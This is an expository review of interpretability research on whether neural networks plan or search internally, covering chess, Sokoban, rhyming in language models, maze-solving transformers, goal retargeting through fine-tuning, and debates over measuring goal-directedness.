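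*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer lines. Probes became less accurate for more distant moves. For the seventh move, which is the player's own fourth, accuracy was low but better than on a random network. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected most types of five-move puzzle, although the effect ranged from strong to barely noticeable.

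The layer-12 head mattered most when the first two moves landed on the same square and the third elsewhere. When all three moves landed on different squares, patching any one head had little effect. This suggests that the network has several specialised mechanisms, as expected if it is a mixture. But Cruz also found signs that Leela processes the third, fifth and seventh moves in similar ways, so the mechanisms may be partly general.

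Cruz then used 609 puzzles to test for alternative lines of play. Disrupting the squares important to one line often made Leela choose the other. This is better evidence that the network has more than one option available. It still doesn't show that Leela evaluates both and picks the better one, because two separate pattern detectors, each favouring a different move, could produce the same switch. But if Leela plays the move favoured by the stronger detector, that is close to a crude evaluation.

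### Routes in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without being given an explicit model of how the game responds to moves. Unlike a transformer, the agent is recurrent. It runs the same layers three times before each move, so it can reuse one procedure.

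Bush and colleagues define a planning agent as one that forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. The evaluation requirement makes this definition stricter than the one in the maze example, and closer to search.

They began by training linear probes on the activations for individual squares. One kind predicted the direction, if any, in which the agent would next push a box off the square. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. These probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. When drawn as arrows, the predictions from activations usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets before the agent had moved along them.

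The researchers tried to change the agent's plan by adding a probe's direction to the activations at a square. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the direction for "never" along the short route, and the direction pointing along the long route at its start. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table compares the success rates with those for random directions of similar size.

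| Layer | Agent's own route, probe directions | Agent's own route, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results for the random directions varied widely between repetitions, but the probe directions did better on average at every layer. In the examples the researchers show, the decoded plan changed along with the behaviour, so the intervention did more than force a single step.

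Extra computation improved the agent's plans. The researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 more rounds of computation. Over those rounds, the plan that the probes read from its activations predicted its later actions with steadily increasing accuracy.

Guez and colleagues (2019) and Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) had already shown that agents of this type perform better with extra time. Bush and colleagues linked that benefit to the agent's plans by examining versions of the agent from the first 50 million steps of training. The more accurately probes could decode a version's plans, the more additional levels that version solved with extra time.

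These experiments show clearly that the agent represents future actions and that these representations guide its behaviour. The evidence that it evaluates plans is weaker and consists of examples. In one, the decoded arrows first trace an obvious but unworkable route, then a longer route replaces it. In another, the agent changes which target it will push a box to. The agent also extends several routes at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, in a way that resembles the standard method of bidirectional search.

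Nobody has identified a representation in this agent of how good each plan is, or changed one to see whether the agent then chooses a different plan. The agent might improve its routes through local corrections, adjusting each square's arrow to fit its neighbours until the arrows form a path. That would be a useful way to find a plan, but would not require comparing complete plans.

### Planning a rhyme

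A language model writing a rhyming couplet has to end the second line with a word that rhymes with the end of the first. It could ignore the rhyme until it reaches that last word, or it could choose the earlier words in the line to lead up to a rhyme.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found preparation of this kind in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that re-expresses the computations of the model's MLP layers as more readable features. In the experiment, as described in *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), the model received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, its activations contained components representing "rabbit".

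Suppressing those components made the model end the line with other rhymes, such as "habit", much more often. It also changed the middle of the line, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". Adding a component for "green" made the model end the line with that word, even though it doesn't rhyme.

In this case, the model was planning, because its representation of a future word shaped the words leading up to it. The switch to "habit" shows that the model could produce another rhyme, but not that it had compared the two rhymes. The evidence also came from a few examples in a model that outside researchers cannot inspect.

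Maar and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They divide planning into a forward part, in which an early position represents something about a later word, and a backward part, in which that representation influences the words in between. To test both, they took lines ending in two different rhymes and computed

s = 1.5 × (average activation for the new rhyme − average activation for the old rhyme)

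They added the steering vector s to the activations at a single position, either the last word of the first line or the line break. Without steering, the model followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered model produced the correct one.

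The researchers also tested whether the middle of the line prepares for the rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Even without the first line, the model produced a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words of the second line must have made that rhyme more likely.

The method also worked on questions with one-noun answers. Steering the models at the question mark from a noun such as "eye" towards one such as "heart" made them use "a" more often and "an" less often before the noun. All 23 models, both base and instruction-tuned, showed this effect, so planning a word or two ahead is not limited to large models or to poetry.

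The evidence for forward planning may have a simpler explanation. The last word of the first line determines the rhyme, so steering at that word may only change the information the model later retrieves from it. The model need not have selected a rhyme in advance.

### Where the rhyme is stored

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined this possibility in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They compared the last word of the first line with the line break after it. If a model stores a plan at the line break, patching the activation there should change the rhyme, even though the original last word is still in the text.

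Probes seemed to find such a plan. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the rhyme word much better than a probe at the first word of the second line. On ordinary text, probes trained to predict a word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the result did not reflect a general ability to predict later words.

In Gemma-3-27B, patching the activations at the line break at layer 33 produced the other rhyme 63% of the time (95% interval 48% to 78%). In the other 13 models, it had almost no effect. Those models relied on the last word of the first line throughout, even when a probe could read the rhyme at the line break.

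In Gemma-3-27B, the influence passed from the last word to the line break at around layer 30. Five attention heads accounted for about 90% of the effect at the line break, while patching any one head alone had no measurable effect. These figures are rough because they come from five pairs of prompts. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma2 9B, but Maar and colleagues could also steer that model at the line break, so the mechanism is probably not unique to Gemma-3-27B.

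The two studies are compatible. A model can attend to "fright" as it writes each word of the next line and choose words that lead towards "night", without storing "night" beforehand. This is a weaker form of planning, because the model may represent only the sound it has to match and choose the word later. The Claude 3.5 Haiku experiment is better evidence that a model represents a particular future word, since suppressing "rabbit" changed the second line while the first stayed the same. None of the rhyme experiments shows a model generating several possible endings and evaluating them.

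### Routes the model does not take

Mazes offer a more direct way to look for alternatives. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) trained small transformers to find paths through graphs, which are in effect mazes written as text. Each prompt listed the connections between numbered points, and the model wrote a route from the start to the goal. Each graph had two correct routes and one decoy, and the three shared no intermediate points.

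The researchers compressed the model's activations from before its first output into a code, and did the same for the routes. They then measured how much one code reveals about another by their mutual information:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log[ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

The sum covers all pairs of code values and is zero if A gives no information about B. For routes of four points, including the start and the goal, the early activations in the models with ordinary next-token training held 7.6 times as much information about the correct route the model did not take as about the decoy. For routes of six points, the ratio was only 1.45. These models also solved fewer of the longer problems, 60% compared with 92% of the shorter ones.

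On the short routes, the activations held more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, as one would expect if the model worked backwards from the goal. The models therefore represented later steps and kept some information about a valid alternative.

But these measurements are correlations, and the researchers did not change the activations to see what effect the alternative had. A network that only marks every point on a path to the goal would carry information about both correct routes without ranking them. To show search, researchers would have to find the network's estimate of how good each route is, lower the estimate for the chosen route, and check that the network takes the other one. None of these studies of chess, Sokoban or language models has done that.

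## What fine-tuning shows about search and goals

Fine-tuning is a kind of search, because the training process measures how well the current weights do and moves to weights that do better. Gan and Isola's RandOpt, which keeps the best of thousands of noisy copies of a network, is the most literal example. But this search runs over weights during training, and it doesn't determine whether the finished network searches when it runs. The same training process could produce a network that compares routes through a maze or one that follows the wider corridor at every fork.

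Fine-tuning can still help tell such networks apart. A researcher can train a network for a new goal, then examine how much of the network changed, where, and what else it can now do.

### What each account predicts

Suppose developers train the robot from the maze example to reach the exit and then fine-tune it to reach a charging point. If its network has a general search mechanism with a replaceable goal, fine-tuning only has to replace "exit" with "charging point". If the network has a collection of heuristics, fine-tuning has to strengthen those that happen to lead to charging points, or build new ones.

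| | General search, replaceable goal | Collection of heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | Small for any goal the network can represent | Small only if a suitable habit exists |
| Place of the change | The same for every goal | Different for each goal |
| Skill at goals it never practised | About as high as for the old goal | Low |

A small change is weak evidence for search, because strengthening an existing habit may also require changing very few weights. An update of only 13 numbers improved a Qwen model's mathematics, but that doesn't show that the model searches. A small change with broad effects isn't enough either. Persona features alter a model's answers on many topics, but they could do so by changing the kind of speaker the model imitates, without searching for ways to reach a goal.

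Skill at goals a system has never practised is the strongest evidence of the three. If a robot had never visited a charging point but took efficient new routes to one as soon as its goal changed, its behaviour would be hard to explain by habit.

### Retargeting the search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), John Wentworth proposed using a replaceable goal, if AI systems turn out to have one, to make them safe. The proposal, "just retarget the search", assumes that a system will develop a general-purpose internal search and will represent concepts in a form that people can recognise. Researchers would then take three steps:

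1. Find the system's internal concept for what they want it to pursue, such as the user's intention.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search so that it aims at that concept.

This would solve the inner alignment problem, which is the risk that a network pursues a different goal from the one its developers trained it for. The developers would still have to work out which goal to choose. Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous, and expects researchers would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it is still forming.

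Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted in the comments that important AI systems will have such a search. Shah considers it a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with little evidence behind it. Search also takes a lot of computation, and a network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten or a million, but then most of its competence lies in which plans it generates, and changing the goal may leave that part unchanged.

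Wentworth replied that search need not mean trying everything. A standard method called A* explores a maze by always extending the most promising route, the one whose last square n has the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the number of steps taken so far and h(n) is an estimate of the steps remaining. The two researchers disagreed about where a network would get that estimate. Shah expected it to be specific to one goal, so that retargeting would mean replacing it too. Wentworth pointed out that one can derive a good estimate for any goal by ignoring some of the constraints. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives

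h(n) = |x − x_goal| + |y − y_goal|

where x and y are the column and row of the square. For a robot in column 2, row 3 and an exit in column 8, row 6, the estimate is 6 + 3 = 9 steps. For a charging point in column 1, row 7, it is 1 + 4 = 5. Changing the goal takes two new numbers. But a network might instead have learned a table of the distance from every square to the exit. The table could be more accurate because it takes the walls into account, and it would be useless for finding the charging point.

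Shah argued that training would favour the table, because gradient descent would tend to fill a network that only ever pursues one goal with shortcuts for that goal. Wentworth had in mind a different design, a network that uses the same search for one subproblem after another. A search that has to serve many subgoals can't depend on shortcuts for one of them, and researchers would retarget only the outermost call. Shah accepted that a network could work this way but still expected real systems to depend more on knowledge of their training domains, with search in a minor role.

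They also disagreed about people. Wentworth thinks humans have a retargetable search, because one person can take on jobs as different as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. But Wentworth adds that most people spend most of their time acting on habit.

Another commenter used the chess program Stockfish to argue that a retargeted system would be weak. Stockfish combines search with extensive specialised knowledge about winning. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, the search would still run, but Stockfish's methods for judging positions and its tables of solved endgames would no longer help. Defenders of the proposal answered that systems able to generalise widely must be less specialised, and that a retargeted system might be good enough if it faced little competition.

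Nobody in this exchange had experimental evidence about trained networks. But the argument about Stockfish suggests that a researcher who changes a network's goal should measure how much skill the network keeps, as well as whether it starts to pursue the new goal.

### Changing what a game-playing agent pursues

*Searching for Goals* describes a direct attempt at retargeting, using an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The player has to survive, fight monsters, gather materials and make tools, and receives a reward for each new achievement. The agent is a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained by reinforcement learning for a billion steps. The paper uses Craftax because a player has to achieve many different subgoals, which might encourage long-range reasoning that the agent could direct at any of them.

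The first search for goals in the agent's activations used linear probes trained to predict what the agent might currently be trying to do. The probes were accurate, but no more accurate than probes given only the agent's observation of the game. Adding the probes' directions to the activations didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

This is weaker evidence against internal goals than it may seem. A player's surroundings and inventory often make the next sensible task obvious, so a probe on the observation is hard to outperform. The agent's overall goal also never changed during training, so the weights could encode it without any activation varying with it. In an earlier study of a maze-solving agent, Mini and colleagues (2023) did find an internal feature imperfectly linked to the true goal, and changing that feature altered where the agent went.

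The second approach used grafting, which Panigrahi and colleagues had applied to language models. The author fine-tuned copies of the Craftax agent for 50 million steps with different rewards, such as one given only for killing cows. A strong penalty discouraged large changes to the weights. The author then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent and measured its average reward over 1,000 games.

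Copying between 500 and 50,000 of a fine-tuned agent's 5 million weights into the original agent was enough for the original to do as well on the fine-tuned agent's reward. With 50,000 copied weights, or 1% of the total, the original agent went after cows, made torches or built bridges across water, depending on which fine-tuned agent the weights came from.

In RoBERTa, grafting the weights that had moved furthest worked poorly unless the researchers also adjusted the selection. The method probably worked without that adjustment in Craftax because the penalty had concentrated the changes in few weights. The Craftax experiment therefore shows that a small change is enough to redirect the agent, but not that ordinary fine-tuning would make such a small change.

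The author also compared the weights that changed most under different rewards, and concludes that the agent has separate sets of weights tied to specific goals, with no common set that one could aim at an arbitrary goal. A large overlap could have pointed to a common set, since two random sets of 25,000 weights would share only about 0.5% of their members. The author thinks the agent has reflexes that researchers can partly retarget, such as approaching coal when it sees some, but no long-range reasoning that they can retarget. Fine-tuning for coal may just strengthen the habits that lead to coal.

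That reading is reasonable, but separate weights don't rule out search. Suppose an agent searches for the plan with the highest total value and stores the value of each object in its own weights:

value of a plan = w_cow × cows + w_coal × coal + w_torch × torches

Fine-tuning for cows would mostly change w_cow and fine-tuning for coal would mostly change w_coal, so the changed weights would hardly overlap even though the same search used both. To distinguish this search from a set of reflexes, a researcher would have to check whether the changed weights all feed into the same later computation.

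The choice of rewards limits the test further. Nearly all of them were for things the original game had already rewarded the first time the agent did them, and the other two were for actions that help the agent move around or explore. The agent had therefore already practised every rewarded behaviour, so both accounts predict success. A harder test would reward something useless in the ordinary game, such as enclosing a cow without killing it, and train the agent only in places where cows and stone are close together. It would then test whether the agent could fetch stone from far away when there was none nearby.

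The agent's original training may also explain why it has reflexes. *EVOKE* (2026) presents a method for training language-model agents that addresses a similar problem. If an agent sees each situation with only one goal, it can learn which action usually follows and ignore the action's consequences. The method therefore keeps the situation fixed and changes the goal. At a shop's checkout page, an agent whose goal is to buy now should place the order, but one whose goal is to revise its selection should return to the cart. This encourages the agent to use what it knows about the consequences of its actions, although it could still memorise an action for each pair of situation and goal.

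The Craftax agent had the same overall reward throughout, so it was under less pressure to keep its goal separate from its skills. A language model, by contrast, receives a different request in almost every conversation. The author also suggests that retargeting may be easier in agents built on language models because pretraining on a vast amount of text may already have taught them about most goals people would want to give them.

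### Planning before and after instruction tuning

Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version can show whether fine-tuning creates planning or changes the goal of an existing planning mechanism. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for Google's Gemma-2-2B in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They distinguish planning from improvisation, in which the model chooses each token only when it reaches that position.

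Their test uses features from sparse autoencoders. Let W be the direction of a feature that is active before the model writes the next token, and let y be a token that the model will write later. The model is planning for y if the feature meets two criteria:

- **Future-token encoding.** When the researchers convert W directly into word scores, y is among the highest-scoring tokens.
- **Precursor influence.** Replacing the activation h with h − αW, for some positive number α, changes the next token and at least one token between it and y, and removes y from the output.

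If a feature meets the first criterion but affects the output only immediately before y, the researchers call it improvisation. They set aside cases where y was already in the prompt or where the intervention produced nonsense.

One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element. Python counts from zero, so the program has to refer to element 1. A feature for "1" was already active eight tokens before the "1", when the model was about to write a comma. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed. The model had written the comma to make room for an instruction it would complete later.

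The researchers took the first 60 programming tasks that the instruction-tuned model solved. They could classify 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The base model solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones (54%).

When the base model failed, it was often still planning. One task asked for the nth tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with n layers:

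T(n) = n(n + 1)(n + 2) / 6

Both models had features for the "2" in this formula before they wrote its opening bracket. The base model also had features for a minus sign, which led it to write 1 + 2(n − 1). For three layers, that gives 5 instead of 10. Suppressing the minus sign made the base model write the correct formula. In another task, arranging digits into the largest possible number, the tuned model planned to sort the digits. The base model planned to use Python's "max" function and never sorted the digits. Suppressing the tuned model's plan made it fail in the same way as the base model.

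Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it. In the pyramid task, the base model had two plans, which is closer to search than having one. Suppressing one plan produced the other, but that doesn't show that the model had evaluated them. The evidence from chess doesn't show evaluation either.

The sample is small and favours the tuned model, because it includes only tasks that the tuned model solved. The study therefore could not detect plans that instruction tuning had damaged. With only 13 planned tasks, the base model's true success rate on them could plausibly be from about 29% to 77%. All six of its failures were on planned tasks. If the failures had fallen at random among the 24 tasks, this would have happened only 1.3% of the time, so the difference between the groups is probably real. Its cause is less clear, because tasks that need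 planning may also be harder in other ways, which may explain some of the failures. The account of competing and wrong plans rests on a few cases that the researchers examined closely.

A broader comparison points in the same direction. Maar and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of nearly all their models, and the tuned versions generally scored higher on measures of planning for rhymes. However, the tuned versions also rhymed better, and planning scores rose with rhyming ability in general. Instruction tuning may have made the models better at detecting when a prompt calls for a rhyme.

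The two studies seem to disagree about small models. Nainani and colleagues found no feature in the tuned Gemma-2-2B that met both criteria, while Maar and colleagues found signs of planning in models with only a billion parameters. Given the line about the carrot that Claude 3.5 Haiku had completed by planning for "rabbit", the tuned Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". But Nainani and colleagues were looking for a plan to write a particular word, and Maar and colleagues mostly tested for a rhyme sound. When Maar and colleagues did try to steer Gemma2 9B towards a particular word, either "night" or "light", they could change its probability by at most 20%, compared with 50% in Gemma3 27B.

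### One planner or many

If models had a general search mechanism, one might expect a model that plans in one task to plan in others too. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tested this in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the simplest task, a model has to complete a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", so it must already represent "accountant" when it chooses between "a" and "an".

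All five models did well when the right article was "a", but only the largest reliably wrote "an". The largest model had features for the upcoming noun, and setting them to zero made "an" less likely. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had similar features but often failed to activate enough of them. Multiplying the strength of the active features by five made these models much better at choosing "an", while multiplying random features did not help. The two models therefore had part of the mechanism but could not use it reliably.

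The same models planned much less when they wrote rhyming couplets. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models switch to the new rhyme about 40% of the time and also changed the words in between. But the new words didn't make the new rhyme any more likely than the original words had. Near the end of the second line, the models retrieved the sound from the first line. A few features did prepare for short phrases, such as "in the night".

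Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models have piecemeal planning abilities rather than a unified mechanism. A model learns to plan in common cases, where planning reduces its training loss most, and may not learn to plan in others. This fits the heuristics account better than the search account. But the evidence comes from fairly small models on short tasks, and a model might have a more general mechanism that it uses only for harder problems.

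They also suggest why reinforcement learning might change this. In pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" is still given the correct "an" from the training text and continues from there. In reinforcement learning, it has to continue from its own mistake, so it may face more pressure to plan. Comparing planning in the same model before and after reinforcement learning would test this idea.

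### Measuring how goal-directed an agent is

An agent may fail to reach a goal because it isn't pursuing it or because it lacks the ability, and its behaviour alone may not show which. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by comparing an agent's actions with what it appeared to believe. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move one step at a time through grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model received the whole grid as text, and the researchers used the A* search algorithm to compute the best moves.

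The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so its success did not depend on particular layouts. When a locked door blocked the way, the model completed the intermediate goal of fetching the key and reached the final goal every time.

When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. They suspect the model had learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games. That looks like a heuristic interfering with the assigned goal.

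To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained probes to reconstruct it from the model's activations just before it started to reason. A small neural network used as a probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On 11 by 11 grids it reached about 76%, compared with 39% for a linear probe. Its top prediction for the position of the agent or the goal was less than two steps off on average. The researchers then checked which moves would have been best if the reconstructed grid had been the real one. The table gives some of the results. A wall density of 1 means a maze without loops.

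| Wall density | Moves that were best on the real grid | Moves that were best on the reconstructed grid | Share of the mistakes that were best on the reconstructed grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 1 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Across grid sizes, 58% of the model's mistakes would have been correct on the reconstructed grid. Arghal and colleagues infer that many of the model's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

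The inference needs a better baseline, such as a comparison with maps that contain random errors of the same size. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so a mistaken move can easily be correct on a wrong map by luck. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the reconstructed one did, which would be surprising if the reconstruction captured what the model believed. Agreement rose when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also makes it easier for some move to count as correct.

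A decoder trained to predict the agent's next ten moves from its activations got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model had reasoned and 66.5% afterwards. Before reasoning, it predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guesses. Random guesses are easy to beat, because an agent crossing an open grid often repeats its last move. After reasoning, the decoder did better on the first few moves and worse on longer sequences, which suggests that reasoning had shifted the model's processing toward its next step.

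Arghal and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that these representations cause the model's actions. Patching one layer at the positions where the probes worked had no effect. The model's choices changed only when the researchers patched every layer at once, and only at the words describing the grid or just before the answer. They also studied a single finished model, so the results can't show whether fine-tuning made it goal-directed. Running the same tests on its base model, or on a version trained with a different goal, would help answer that.

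### Whether a network's goals are inside it

Some philosophers doubt that such measurements could ever identify a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness is not an objective property of a system. In their view, a measurement shows how well a particular model of goals fits the system's behaviour.

Some of their objections concern behaviour. In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues defined a system as directed at a goal to the extent that one can predict its actions by assuming it optimises for that goal. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a mouse running towards cheese. The mouse might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry, and each goal predicts the same run. Adding a second mouse makes the calculations much harder, because each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do.

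Looking inside the mouse may not show whether it is searching for cheese. Different mechanisms can produce the same pursuit of cheese, so there may be no common internal sign of it. Part of a goal can also lie outside the agent. If a mouse represents its target only as "something yellow", whether it is searching for cheese depends on what is yellow in its surroundings.

Rajcic and Søgaard supported the argument with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, then trained linear and nonlinear classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Neither kind of classifier did better than chance.

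The classifier's failure on unrelated networks is weak evidence about goals in general. Two equivalent networks' weights can look very different just because their neurons are in a different order. Running the networks on a few examples could have revealed their tasks immediately. Fine-tuned copies of one base model are also easier to compare, since they start from the same weights. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* had some success identifying the kind of training from weight updates alone. This falls short of reading a goal, but it shows that the failure on unrelated networks doesn't carry over to fine-tuning.

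One can also answer the argument about the yellow target. If researchers found that the mouse represents only "yellow", they could predict that it would run to a bar of yellow soap, which an observer who had seen it only with cheese might not expect. Predicting this kind of mismatch, which worried Hubinger and colleagues, matters more for safety than whether "cheese" is the right name for the goal.

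The problem of telling similar goals apart is harder to solve. Researchers can rule out some candidate goals by changing a feature and watching where the mouse goes, but some finer distinctions will always remain untested. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. They prefer to observe agents in realistic simulations with other agents, without first deciding what the agents' goals are. They concede that people may later use AI agents in ways that today's simulations leave out.
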